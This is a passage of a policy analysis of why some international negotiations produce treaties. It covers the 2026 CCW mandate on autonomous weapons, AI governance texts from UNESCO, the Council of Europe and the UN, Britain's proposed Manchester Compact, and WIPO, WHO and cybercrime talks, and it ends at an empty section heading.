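The final document instructs the GGE to draw up an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed.

The experts must recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and their report is due at the parties' 2028 meeting.

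The table, based on 日本時事新聞's comparison of the documents, shows how the result relates to the proposals.

| | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nonbinding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted | Instrument, legal force open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

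The supporters of a protocol got their 2028 deadline, and the United States got its ten days. But the deadline is for a report, which the group can deliver without producing an instrument that anyone adopts.

### Step forward or diluted mandate

The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). It argued that states could still make progress despite geopolitical tensions and that all the main military powers had accepted the need for an instrument, but conceded that consensus had ruled out the binding mandate most states wanted. Switzerland had presided over the conference and brokered the deal with Peru, so it was partly judging its own work.

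Some evidence still supports the ministry. The new mandate is for an instrument itself, whereas the previous one was for elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

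The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate they did agree on "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". Løvold points out that Russia and the United States can still veto any later move to binding rules, by blocking the draft, the recommendation about its legal form, or the decision to adopt a protocol.

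The critics have the better argument. The 2021 mandate already told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus", and a year of work under it produced no treaty text. Thöni told AFP that the next stage should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, but the parties had just removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate. Experts can still discuss a ban, but opponents can now say that the parties considered the idea and dropped it.

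A mandate that leaves the outcome's legal force open can still lead to a binding treaty, as WIPO's 2009 mandate on genetic resources did. But WIPO members who wanted that treaty could threaten to call a vote, which CCW parties cannot do under their consensus rule.

The United States let other WIPO members adopt the genetic resources treaty and stayed out of it, and it could do the same with a CCW protocol. It probably objects to a protocol because one with wide support would become the standard by which other countries judge American weapons, and because allies that joined might hesitate to fight alongside American forces. The earlier bans on landmines and cluster munitions give it some reason to worry.

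### Two treaties made outside the CCW

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but would not ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on them. Austria wrote the first drafts. Governments settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. When the others refused, it declined to sign.

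The same thing happened with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. The CCW's review conference of November 2006 could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, so Norway started separate talks. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a convention that bans the weapons.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
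|---|---|---|
| Led by | Canada | Norway |
| Adopted | September 1997 | May 2008 |
| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Parties, roughly | 160 | 110 |
| Never joined | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |

Both were cases of forum shifting, but unlike in the patent talks, the states that left were mostly small and middle-sized. They escaped a forum where the major powers had a veto, but gave up those powers' participation.

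Parties to the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost ceased, even among countries outside the treaty. Parties to the cluster munitions convention finished destroying their declared stocks in December 2023. Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined both treaties without waiting for the United States.

Negotiators of the 2008 cluster munitions treaty made joining easier for American allies by letting them take part in operations with countries that still use the weapons. They also exempted weapons that release fewer than ten submunitions, provided each submunition can detect and attack a single target and meets certain other conditions. The exemption treated a sensor that picks the target as a protection for civilians, which lends some support to the American argument about autonomy.

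But neither treaty stopped the countries that stayed out from using or supplying these weapons. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, and both countries have fired cluster munitions. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine is a party to the mine ban. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all close to Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban, and Lithuania left the cluster convention.

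Major powers have also lost under the consensus rule. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About fifty states, many of them parties to the 2008 convention, rejected the weaker standard, and the draft failed.

### Whether the same route suits autonomous weapons

A ban on mines is fairly easy to check because inspectors can count the mines and watch an army destroy them. Limits on autonomy are harder to check because autonomy depends mostly on software. A drone could require an operator's approval for each attack one day and, after an update, attack without it the next. A treaty without Russia, China and the United States would therefore depend heavily on its members' good faith, and it would leave out the countries most likely to build such weapons in large numbers.

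日本時事新聞 argues that if North Korea, Russia and China do not join, a protocol would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The withdrawals from the mine ban show that governments take such arguments seriously once they feel threatened. But Japan accepted the same imbalance when it joined the bans on mines and cluster munitions, so this argument alone need not keep it out of a protocol.

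Campaigners against autonomous weapons also have less visible harm to point to than campaigners against landmines had. By the 1990s, mines had killed or maimed many thousands of civilians, and campaigners could bring survivors to meet ministers. Activists cited by ABC News say armies have used drones that strike targets independently only in some select cases. Supporters of a treaty want to act before such weapons are common, as governments did with blinding lasers, but rallying voters is harder when most of the injuries haven't happened yet.

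### The General Assembly's votes

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a single state cannot block a resolution. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States had voted for the Assembly's 2024 resolution on the subject, which only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed.

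The October vote is weaker evidence for taking the talks out of the CCW than it looks. The resolution called on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations, so a government could vote for it and still oppose taking the subject elsewhere. Assembly resolutions of this kind also do not bind states.

The Assembly could go further. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a UN conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. This worked because most of the large exporters had helped to write the treaty and found the result acceptable. In 2016 the Assembly convened negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban, although most nuclear-armed states opposed them. The treaty followed in 2017, and none of those states has joined it.

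Talks on autonomous weapons could follow either precedent. If the GGE produced a good draft by 2028 and only two or three states refused to adopt it, supporters could take it to the Assembly, as they did with the arms trade text. If the draft lacked substance, supporters would have to start again with a smaller group, as Canada and Norway did, or ask the Assembly to convene a conference.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now pursue rules elsewhere. No government appears to have offered to lead a process by 5 December 2026. Canada and Norway acted within months of a clear failure at the CCW. The November mandate makes a similar move harder, because a hesitant government can reply that the experts will be working until 2028.

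## AI agreements reached in other international forums

While the CCW's parties were still arguing about whether to negotiate, governments agreed on AI texts in three other forums. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty in 2024. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular global meeting on AI. Britain also hopes for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of large economies, but governments have yet to negotiate it.

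| Text | Drafting | Who takes part | Decision rule | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | 2019 to 2021 | 193 member states | Majority possible, consensus used | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Study from 2019, negotiation 2022 to 2024 | 46 members, the EU and 11 other states | Two thirds of members' votes | Binds states that ratify, once in force |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | September 2024 to August 2025 | 193 member states | Majority possible, no vote taken | None |
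| Manchester Compact | Not begun | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Undecided, probably none |

### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's members asked for a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2019. A group of 24 experts wrote the first draft in 2020, governments revised it in 2021, and the General Conference adopted it on 23 November that year. Two years is quick for a text that 193 states accepted, and they probably agreed so fast mainly because it is not binding. Members only have to submit a recommendation to their own authorities and report on what they have done.

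In UNESCO's recommendation on AI, governments agreed that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted this, although its police use facial recognition on a very large scale, and UNESCO cannot make any member comply. Several of the states that accepted the recommendation would almost certainly have refused to join a treaty with the same clause.

The United States and Israel had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and took no part in the decision. The United States rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

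UNESCO has followed up mainly with "readiness assessments", in which its staff and local experts review a country's laws, skills and infrastructure and suggest changes. Dozens of countries, most of them developing, have started one. Chile was the first to finish and then revised its national AI policy. In 2024 eight companies, including Microsoft, voluntarily promised to apply the recommendation in their own work.

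This record shows that the text helps governments that want advice on writing AI policy, but there is much less evidence that it has stopped a government or company from doing something it wanted to do.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) follows the drafts from that study to the final text. The committee suggested a framework convention, which states broad principles and leaves each country to decide how to carry them out. It reasoned that detailed rules might be premature, that states would be more willing to join a framework convention, and that rigid rules might hold back innovation.

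A second committee began negotiating in 2022, and the Council's ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. Only members could vote, but 11 other states took part in the drafting. Five were Latin American (Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Developing countries therefore had a small role. No African state took part, nor did China or India. Russia had lost its membership in March 2022 after invading Ukraine.

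The first drafts covered AI systems whether public bodies or private companies were responsible for them, and gave people specific rights, such as having a human review a decision or knowing that they were dealing with a machine. The draft of July 2023 dropped the direct rules for companies and nearly all of these rights. Campaigners blamed the United States for weakening the text, but the negotiating record is confidential, and Stoyanova concludes that any one state's influence is difficult to document.

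To see how the final terms work, suppose a welfare office, a bank and an intelligence agency in the same country all buy a system that ranks people by risk.

The welfare office must follow the treaty's principles, including transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, even if it hires a contractor to run the system.

The treaty requires the country to "address" the risks from the bank's use, but lets it choose between applying the treaty's principles to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures". Each country must declare which it will do. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) accepts that voluntary measures can be enough, so a government that relied partly on the bank's own code of conduct might meet its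 obligation. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice.

A country does not have to apply the Council of Europe's AI convention to work that protects its national security, whether an intelligence agency or a private contractor does that work. The work must still comply with international law, including any human rights treaties the country has joined. The convention applies to ordinary policing unless national security is at stake.

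The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. According to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the American campaign group CAIDP, it also proposed limits on the security exemption. The ministers kept the exemption.

Negotiators settled military uses more easily, because the Council's founding statute already excludes national defence from its work. They also exempted research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI company could therefore train and study a powerful model internally without the treaty applying, but the treaty would normally cover the model once the company released it.

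The Council of Europe admitted 68 representatives of civil society and industry as observers, but member states and the other negotiating governments did the difficult drafting in closed sessions. That makes it hard to say how much companies influenced the result. The Council has since worked with companies, and in October 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI (Council of Europe, 2026).

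### One ratification in two years

The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026, as of late October 2026, so it was not in force.

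The EU's ratification counts toward the five required, but not toward the three that must come from Council members, because the EU is not a member. No EU country has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of them have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Of the 11 outside states, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, leaving six that have not, four of them Latin American.

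The EU was well placed to go first because it already had the AI Act and could use it to implement the treaty. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Costa Rica and Spain led several months of talks in New York to work out the terms. The fourth revision of the draft, dated 17 July 2025, limited both bodies to non-military AI, which kept the dispute over autonomous weapons out of the talks.

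The General Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to a UN press release. The United States was willing to vote alone that day but did not request a vote on the AI resolution, which suggests that it considered the resolution harmless enough to let through.

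The panel and the Dialogue have modest mandates. The panel's 40 members summarise existing research and do not prescribe policy. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's purpose as "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". Like WIPO's information sessions on AI, the Dialogue has no authority to draft rules.

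American opposition became more open after the resolution passed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under the CCW's consensus rule, either country could have stopped the appointments.

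The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service reports more than 170 countries. Companies, academics and campaigners spoke alongside governments.

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups, interpreted the choice as an attempt to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually lead such talks. Developing countries also had a practical interest in attending. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips, computing power and AI skills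 are concentrated in the United States and China.

Before the meeting, the Salvadoran co-chair, Egriselda López, had spoken of tangible outcomes. The meeting's main product was a summary by the two co-chairs, which records "convergence" on closing the gap between rich and poor countries, building skills and infrastructure, and protecting human rights and children. Much like a chair's text at WIPO, the summary gives the co-chairs' conclusions about the discussion and does not commit any government to anything.

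### Trading legal force for members

The three finished texts broadly fit a pattern in which governments give up legal force to get wider participation. UNESCO and the General Assembly included nearly every country and adopted non-binding texts, while the Council of Europe negotiated a treaty among 57 states.

But the Council also invited the United States and other non-members so that the treaty could spread beyond Europe, and the direct rules for companies disappeared while those states were taking part. If the American position was the cause, the Council made a large concession for a signature that has not led to ratification. The United States similarly helped to shape the performers' treaty of 2012 and then stayed out. A purely European treaty might have kept stricter rules for companies, but it would have added little for the 27 countries that already have the AI Act.

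Stoyanova is more positive about the result. She argues that general wording need not mean weak obligations, because states must carry out the treaty consistently with human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other treaties when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights, so the AI treaty might influence its judgments, perhaps even against countries that have not ratified it. This is plausible but untested in court.

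More than two years after ministers adopted the convention, it still bound nobody, while UNESCO was already running assessments. This partly supports the American argument in the CCW that governments can apply a nonbinding text sooner. However, governments can stop following UNESCO's advice at any time, and some that followed it might have adopted the same policies anyway.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

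Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for AI. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from people who would misuse it.

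Burnham has not said whether the compact would be binding, who would choose the independent experts or what would happen to a country that ignored it. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami this month. The institute has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Those limitations are a good reason to want a compact, but they also make the first guardrail hard to put into practice.

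Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before announcing the plan and intended to call OpenAI's chief executive. He offered to have the institute independently evaluate the companies' models and asked them to be transparent, but announced no new legal duties for them.

The G20 is much smaller than the UN, but it includes the United States, China, Russia, India and Brazil. Most developing countries would be represented only through the African Union or not at all. The United States, which holds the 2026 presidency, has also kept South Africa out of this year's meetings.

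G20 members work by consensus, have no procedure for adopting treaties and normally issue political declarations. They can agree quickly on general content. In June 2019 they endorsed AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had adopted weeks earlier. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. A compact on advanced AI would be much less valuable without the United States, because most of the leading developers are American.

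Britain has a mixed record as a broker of AI agreements. It hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, but in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. The government now wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2024 and could ratify it. It may not need a new AI law to do so, because the treaty lets countries rely on existing laws and voluntary measures.

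## What separates the agreements from the stalemates

The Council of Europe's AI treaty took about five years from the first study to adoption, and UNESCO's recommendation took two. WIPO members have usually needed far longer, and they still have no treaty on half of the subjects in the table below. The years in the table run from when members took up a subject until they adopted a treaty or halted the talks (as with patents in 2006), or until December 2026 if the talks are unfinished.

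| Talks | Result and years | Decision rule | Rich countries split? | Who stood to lose money | Linked to other talks? | Mandate | Chair or host | Optional clauses | Outside alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind readers | Treaty, 4 | Consensus | Not by late 2012 | Publishers, a little | Separated in 2010 | Legal form open | Morocco hosted | Yes | Voluntary licences |
| Performers | Treaty, 16 | Consensus | Until 2010 | Studios, a little | No | Clear | China hosted | Yes | Contracts |
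| Designs | Treaty, 20 | Consensus | No | Almost nobody | To genetic resources | Clear | Saudi Arabia hosted | Yes | National rules |
| Genetic resources | Treaty, 24 | Consensus, with votes threatened | Yes | Patent applicants, a little | To designs | Legal form open | Goss drafted | Few | National disclosure laws |
| Patents | Halted, 6 | Consensus | On the grace period | Buyers in poorer countries, possibly a lot | To development issues | Scope disputed | Idris brokered a plan | No | Cooperation among offices |
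| Libraries and schools | Open, 22 | Consensus | No | Textbook publishers, possibly a lot | To broadcasting | Legal form open | Chair drafted | Undecided | National law |
| Traditional knowledge | Open, 26 | Consensus | Mostly not | Companies using it, possibly a lot | To cultural expressions | Legal form open | No host | Undecided | National law |
| Broadcasting | Open, 28 | Consensus | Yes | Film producers, possibly a lot | To exceptions | Detailed but disputed | Chair drafted | Yes | Copyright |

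### What tracks the outcome

Expected financial loss tracks the outcome most closely. By the time states adopted each of the four treaties, nobody expected to lose much money from it. In the other four negotiations, a group with influence over at least one government still feared a large loss.

This is partly hindsight, because the drug industry fought disclosure for years and film studios lobbied hard over braille books. Negotiators also reduced what the treaties demanded of industry during the talks, by leaving films out of one and limiting the revocation of patents in another. A treaty for schools would be harder to narrow in this way, because textbooks are what schools want to copy. Modest demands don't guarantee agreement either, since states have not agreed even on exceptions for preserving old books.

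It also matters whether a reluctant government can stay out of a treaty without much harm to its own companies. The United States, Japan and South Korea could let the genetic resources treaty pass because their companies already faced disclosure requirements in many other countries. A broad broadcasting treaty, by contrast, would affect American film producers abroad even if the United States stayed out. Publishers would likewise face new copyright exceptions in every country that adopted them, whether or not their home governments joined.

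The patent talks fit this explanation less well, because any developing country could have declined to ratify the treaty. But trade agreements with the United States and the European Union often require the weaker partner to join WIPO treaties, so blocking the treaty was safer than counting on the option not to ratify it.

A split among rich countries can hinder or help a treaty, depending on who wants it. When rich countries want a treaty for their own industries, they first have to agree on its contents. Disagreement among them delayed the performers' treaty and still holds up the broadcasting treaty. When developing countries want a treaty, they need some rich countries to side with them. The European Union, Switzerland and Australia did so on genetic resources, but no large developed economy has done so on a binding instrument for libraries and schools.

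Linking subjects has also been part of both successes and failures. In theory it helps, because a government that gains nothing from one subject can accept it in return for another. The 2022 package worked this way by giving each side a conference it wanted. The link between broadcasting and exceptions offers no such trade to the United States, which opposes a broad broadcasting treaty and binding rules on exceptions. Delegations secured the treaty for blind readers by taking it out of a package.

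### What does not track it

Optional clauses helped close three of the four deals and look necessary in some disputes. They are not sufficient, though, since the broadcasting draft has several and remains stalled.

Since 2007, the broadcasting talks have had the most detailed mandate. The mandate on genetic resources led to a binding treaty even though it left the legal force of the instrument open. Goss adds that renewing the IGC's mandate every two years used up negotiating time and gave members chances to weaken the mandate. The IGC still produced the treaty.

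Stalled committees have had active chairs too, including those who have rewritten the broadcasting text since 2022. Having a host country is a little more closely associated with success, but a country can only host a conference that members have agreed to hold. Morocco hosted both the consultations that began the collapse of the patent talks in 2005 and the conference that adopted the treaty for blind readers in 2013.

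Governments had some alternative to a WIPO treaty in every case. Goss lists five agreements that states adopted outside WIPO on related subjects between 2001 and 2010, including the Nagoya Protocol on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. These agreements complicated the IGC's work but did not replace it. An alternative did more damage to the patent talks, because the large patent offices got part of what they wanted by sharing search results.

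Delegates worked by consensus in all eight negotiations, so consensus alone cannot explain why four of them succeeded, though it may explain why most took so long.

### Estimating how long a treaty takes

The four finished negotiations took 16 years on average. That figure understates how long negotiations take because it leaves out the unfinished ones, which include the two oldest.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends and some of the patients are still alive. They often use the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each unfinished case until it was last observed and then drops it, without guessing when it will end. For WIPO, the method would classify unfinished talks as "not yet concluded".

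The calculation treats all eight negotiations as if they began on the same day. After four years, the talks on blind readers produce a treaty, so seven of the eight, or 88%, still have none. In year six the patent talks stop without a treaty. The 88% does not change, but only six negotiations remain in the count. In year 16 the performers' talks succeed, and five of those six continue. Multiplying 88% by five sixths gives 73%. The remaining steps work the same way.

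| Year | Event | Talks in the count just before | Multiply by | Estimated share without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Treaty for blind readers | 8 | 7/8 | 88% |
| 6 | Patent talks halted | 7 | No change | 88% |
| 16 | Performers' treaty | 6 | 5/6 | 73% |
| 20 | Design treaty | 5 | 4/5 | 58% |
| 22 | Library and school talks unfinished | 4 | No change | 58% |
| 24 | Genetic resources treaty | 3 | 2/3 | 39% |
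| 26 | Traditional knowledge talks unfinished | 2 | No change | 39% |
| 28 | Broadcasting talks unfinished | 1 | No change | 39% |

The share first drops below half in year 24, so the estimated median is 24 years. Adding the formalities treaties on patents (1995 to 2000) and trademarks (2002 to 2006) lowers it to 20. Both estimates use Daren Tang's statement that the design talks took 20 years. Counting those talks from 2006 instead, after the same committee had finished its trademark treaty, leaves the first estimate at 24 and lowers the second to 18.

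These numbers are fragile. If members had not struck their bargain in 2022 and the genetic resources talks were still going, the share without a treaty would have stayed at 58% and there would be no median. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly zero to 78% for the share still unfinished after 24 years.

The method also assumes that talks which leave the count early had the same prospects as those that stay in. This is wrong for patents, where members stopped the talks because they were failing. Counting the patent talks as unfinished for the whole 26 years since 2000 still gives a median of 24 years. Adding the two earlier failures, the revision of the Paris Convention and the 1991 patent conference, also gives 24, because both would drop out of the count before year 16. Since adding two failures barely changes the median, it is a poor guide to the risk of failure.

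The eight cases are in the sample because they were long, contested or famous, and somebody else could divide them differently. For example, genetic resources and traditional knowledge share a committee, and access for blind readers was once part of the talks on exceptions. The count also records only whether a treaty was adopted, and neither of the 2024 treaties is in force.

### How this compares with trade talks

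Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average to negotiate. Their statistical estimates imply that doubling the number of countries lowers the rate at which talks conclude by about 36%, and that including countries from more than one region halves it. Talks among richer and more open economies finished sooner.

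The 28-month figure excludes failed talks because the sample contains only signed agreements. The contrast with WIPO is still striking, and the number of parties probably explains part of it. Global trade rounds took six months with 23 participants in 1947 and 91 months with 123 participants between 1986 and 1994. But WIPO's membership was much the same for its successful talks as for its stalled ones, so the number of parties cannot explain why some succeeded and others stalled.

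Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied the negotiation of 168 agreements and found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, security talks were longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. WIPO's record does not fit this very well. Its Director General proposed the study that led to the failed patent conference of 1991, while an association of blind people drafted the first text of the quickest treaty in the table.

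### Consensus and vetoes

*Decision-Making in International Organizations* (Gould, 2016) coded the decision rules of 219 organisations and found that the use of consensus rose abruptly and widely. Gould argues that this change made decisions more opaque. WIPO's informal meetings, which leave almost no public record, are a good example.

*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how requiring everyone to agree can cause delay even when everyone would gain from a quick deal. The players divide a fixed gain. Before each round, each can announce that it will reject any offer below a certain amount, and there is some chance that it will later be able to back down. One player, chosen at random, then proposes a division and the others vote.

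Suppose five states can share a gain of 100, and three of them announce that they will refuse anything less than 40. If all five must agree and the three hold firm, their demands total 120 and there is no deal. If four votes are enough, the others can leave out one of the three, and 20 remains for the two states that made no demands. A state that fears being left out has less reason to make an extreme demand.

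In the model, unanimity always allows an outcome with costly delay. It also allows an efficient outcome, but only if there are few players and their announcements are likely enough to hold. Delay disappears under any rule that lets a deal pass without every player's consent. Miettinen and Vanberg conclude that unanimity does the most damage when there are many parties and long gaps between sessions. WIPO's committees fit that description well.

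The events of July 2022 fit the model too, because the votes on Ukraine made it less certain that an objection could block a conference. But the model assumes that every player gains from a deal, whereas the United States would rather have no broadcasting treaty than a broad one. It also assumes that the result binds every player, but a WIPO member can let others adopt a treaty and then not join.

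In political science, a veto player is a person or group whose consent is necessary for a decision. Veto player theory, which George Tsebelis developed mainly to compare national governments, predicts that change becomes harder when there are more veto players and their views are further apart. Every WIPO member has a veto in practice, so counting vetoes predicts the same result in all eight cases. Counting only the members willing to use their veto on a given subject gives better predictions. The dispute over performers was mainly between the United States and the European Union, and the talks finished soon after the two agreed. On broadcasting, the United States, the EU and the African Group each reject something that another of them insists on.

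Clauses that lower the stakes also seem to help. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that in a random sample of international agreements, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or with an otherwise short life. The end date need not be the cause, since governments may choose short agreements for easy subjects. WIPO treaties normally have no end date, but the genetic resources treaty has a partial substitute, a review at which members can reconsider what they left out.

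### The general decline in treaty-making

WIPO's stalled talks are part of a wider slowdown. *When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) counted about 35 new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, 20 between 2000 and 2010, and none from 2011 to 2013. The last figure is slightly too low because it omits the Arms Trade Treaty of April 2013. The paper drew on more than 30 case studies and argued that governments had turned to informal agreements, partly because so many treaties already existed and partly because formal procedures had become too rigid.

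WIPO's move to toolkits and studies matches this description. But the UN list omits WIPO's treaties because states deposit them with WIPO itself. Members adopted the performers' treaty in 2012 and the treaty for blind readers in 2013, when the UN list was almost empty.

*Treaty Stasis* (2017), an essay by a lawyer who works on international agreements, warns against treating every decline in new treaties as a failure, because it can be a normal sign that the existing ones work. This may be true of some patent questions, since the large patent offices cooperate without a new treaty, but it does not help a library that cannot lawfully send a copy abroad.

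Kravik (2021), in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, attributes the stagnation mainly to great-power rivalry. Kravik, a Norwegian foreign ministry official, contrasts other fields with the law of the sea, where states have kept making new rules partly because they avoided forums that decide only by consensus. The rivalry explanation fits the talks on autonomous weapons better than it fits WIPO. A split between the United States and its European allies is holding up the broadcasting treaty, and WIPO members concluded two treaties in 2024, when relations between Russia and the West were very bad.

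### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

In December 2021, the World Health Organization's members decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they adopted it on 20 May 2025. The WHO can adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, and a committee of its Assembly approved this one by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States had already left the talks.

Members finished in three and a half years partly by postponing the hardest subject, the sharing of pathogens and benefits, to an annex. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share dangerous viruses and their genetic data, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies make from them. The dispute over this system is close to the old one at WIPO over genetic resources, and it divides governments in much the same way.

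The annex missed its first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. In September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens it should cover and what laboratories and databases would have to do. Several delegations saw no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), a Third World Network report that quotes none of them by name. In November Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The new deadline is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

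WIPO negotiators also postponed a hard question when they left genetic data out of the 2024 treaty, but countries can ratify that treaty without an answer. The WHO's pandemic agreement does not open for signature until the Assembly has adopted the annex. Postponing a dispute produced an adopted text in both cases, but the dispute at the WHO can still keep the whole treaty from opening for signature.

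### A cybercrime treaty with voting available

Kravik recounts that the UN General Assembly voted in December 2019 to create a committee to write a convention on cybercrime. Russia had sponsored the idea, and the United States and the EU objected because they feared governments would use the convention to suppress free expression. The committee had to seek consensus, but its rules allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance if that failed.

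The Assembly adopted the cybercrime convention without a vote in December 2024, after five years of work on a subject that divided the great powers. Opponents stayed in the negotiations and bargained for safeguards, presumably because leaving would not have stopped the others. The possibility of a vote seems to have mattered more than voting itself, as it did at WIPO in 2022. One case cannot prove this, and many of the states already had experience with the Council of Europe's older cybercrime convention, which gave them wording to copy.

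### E-commerce rules for 67 members

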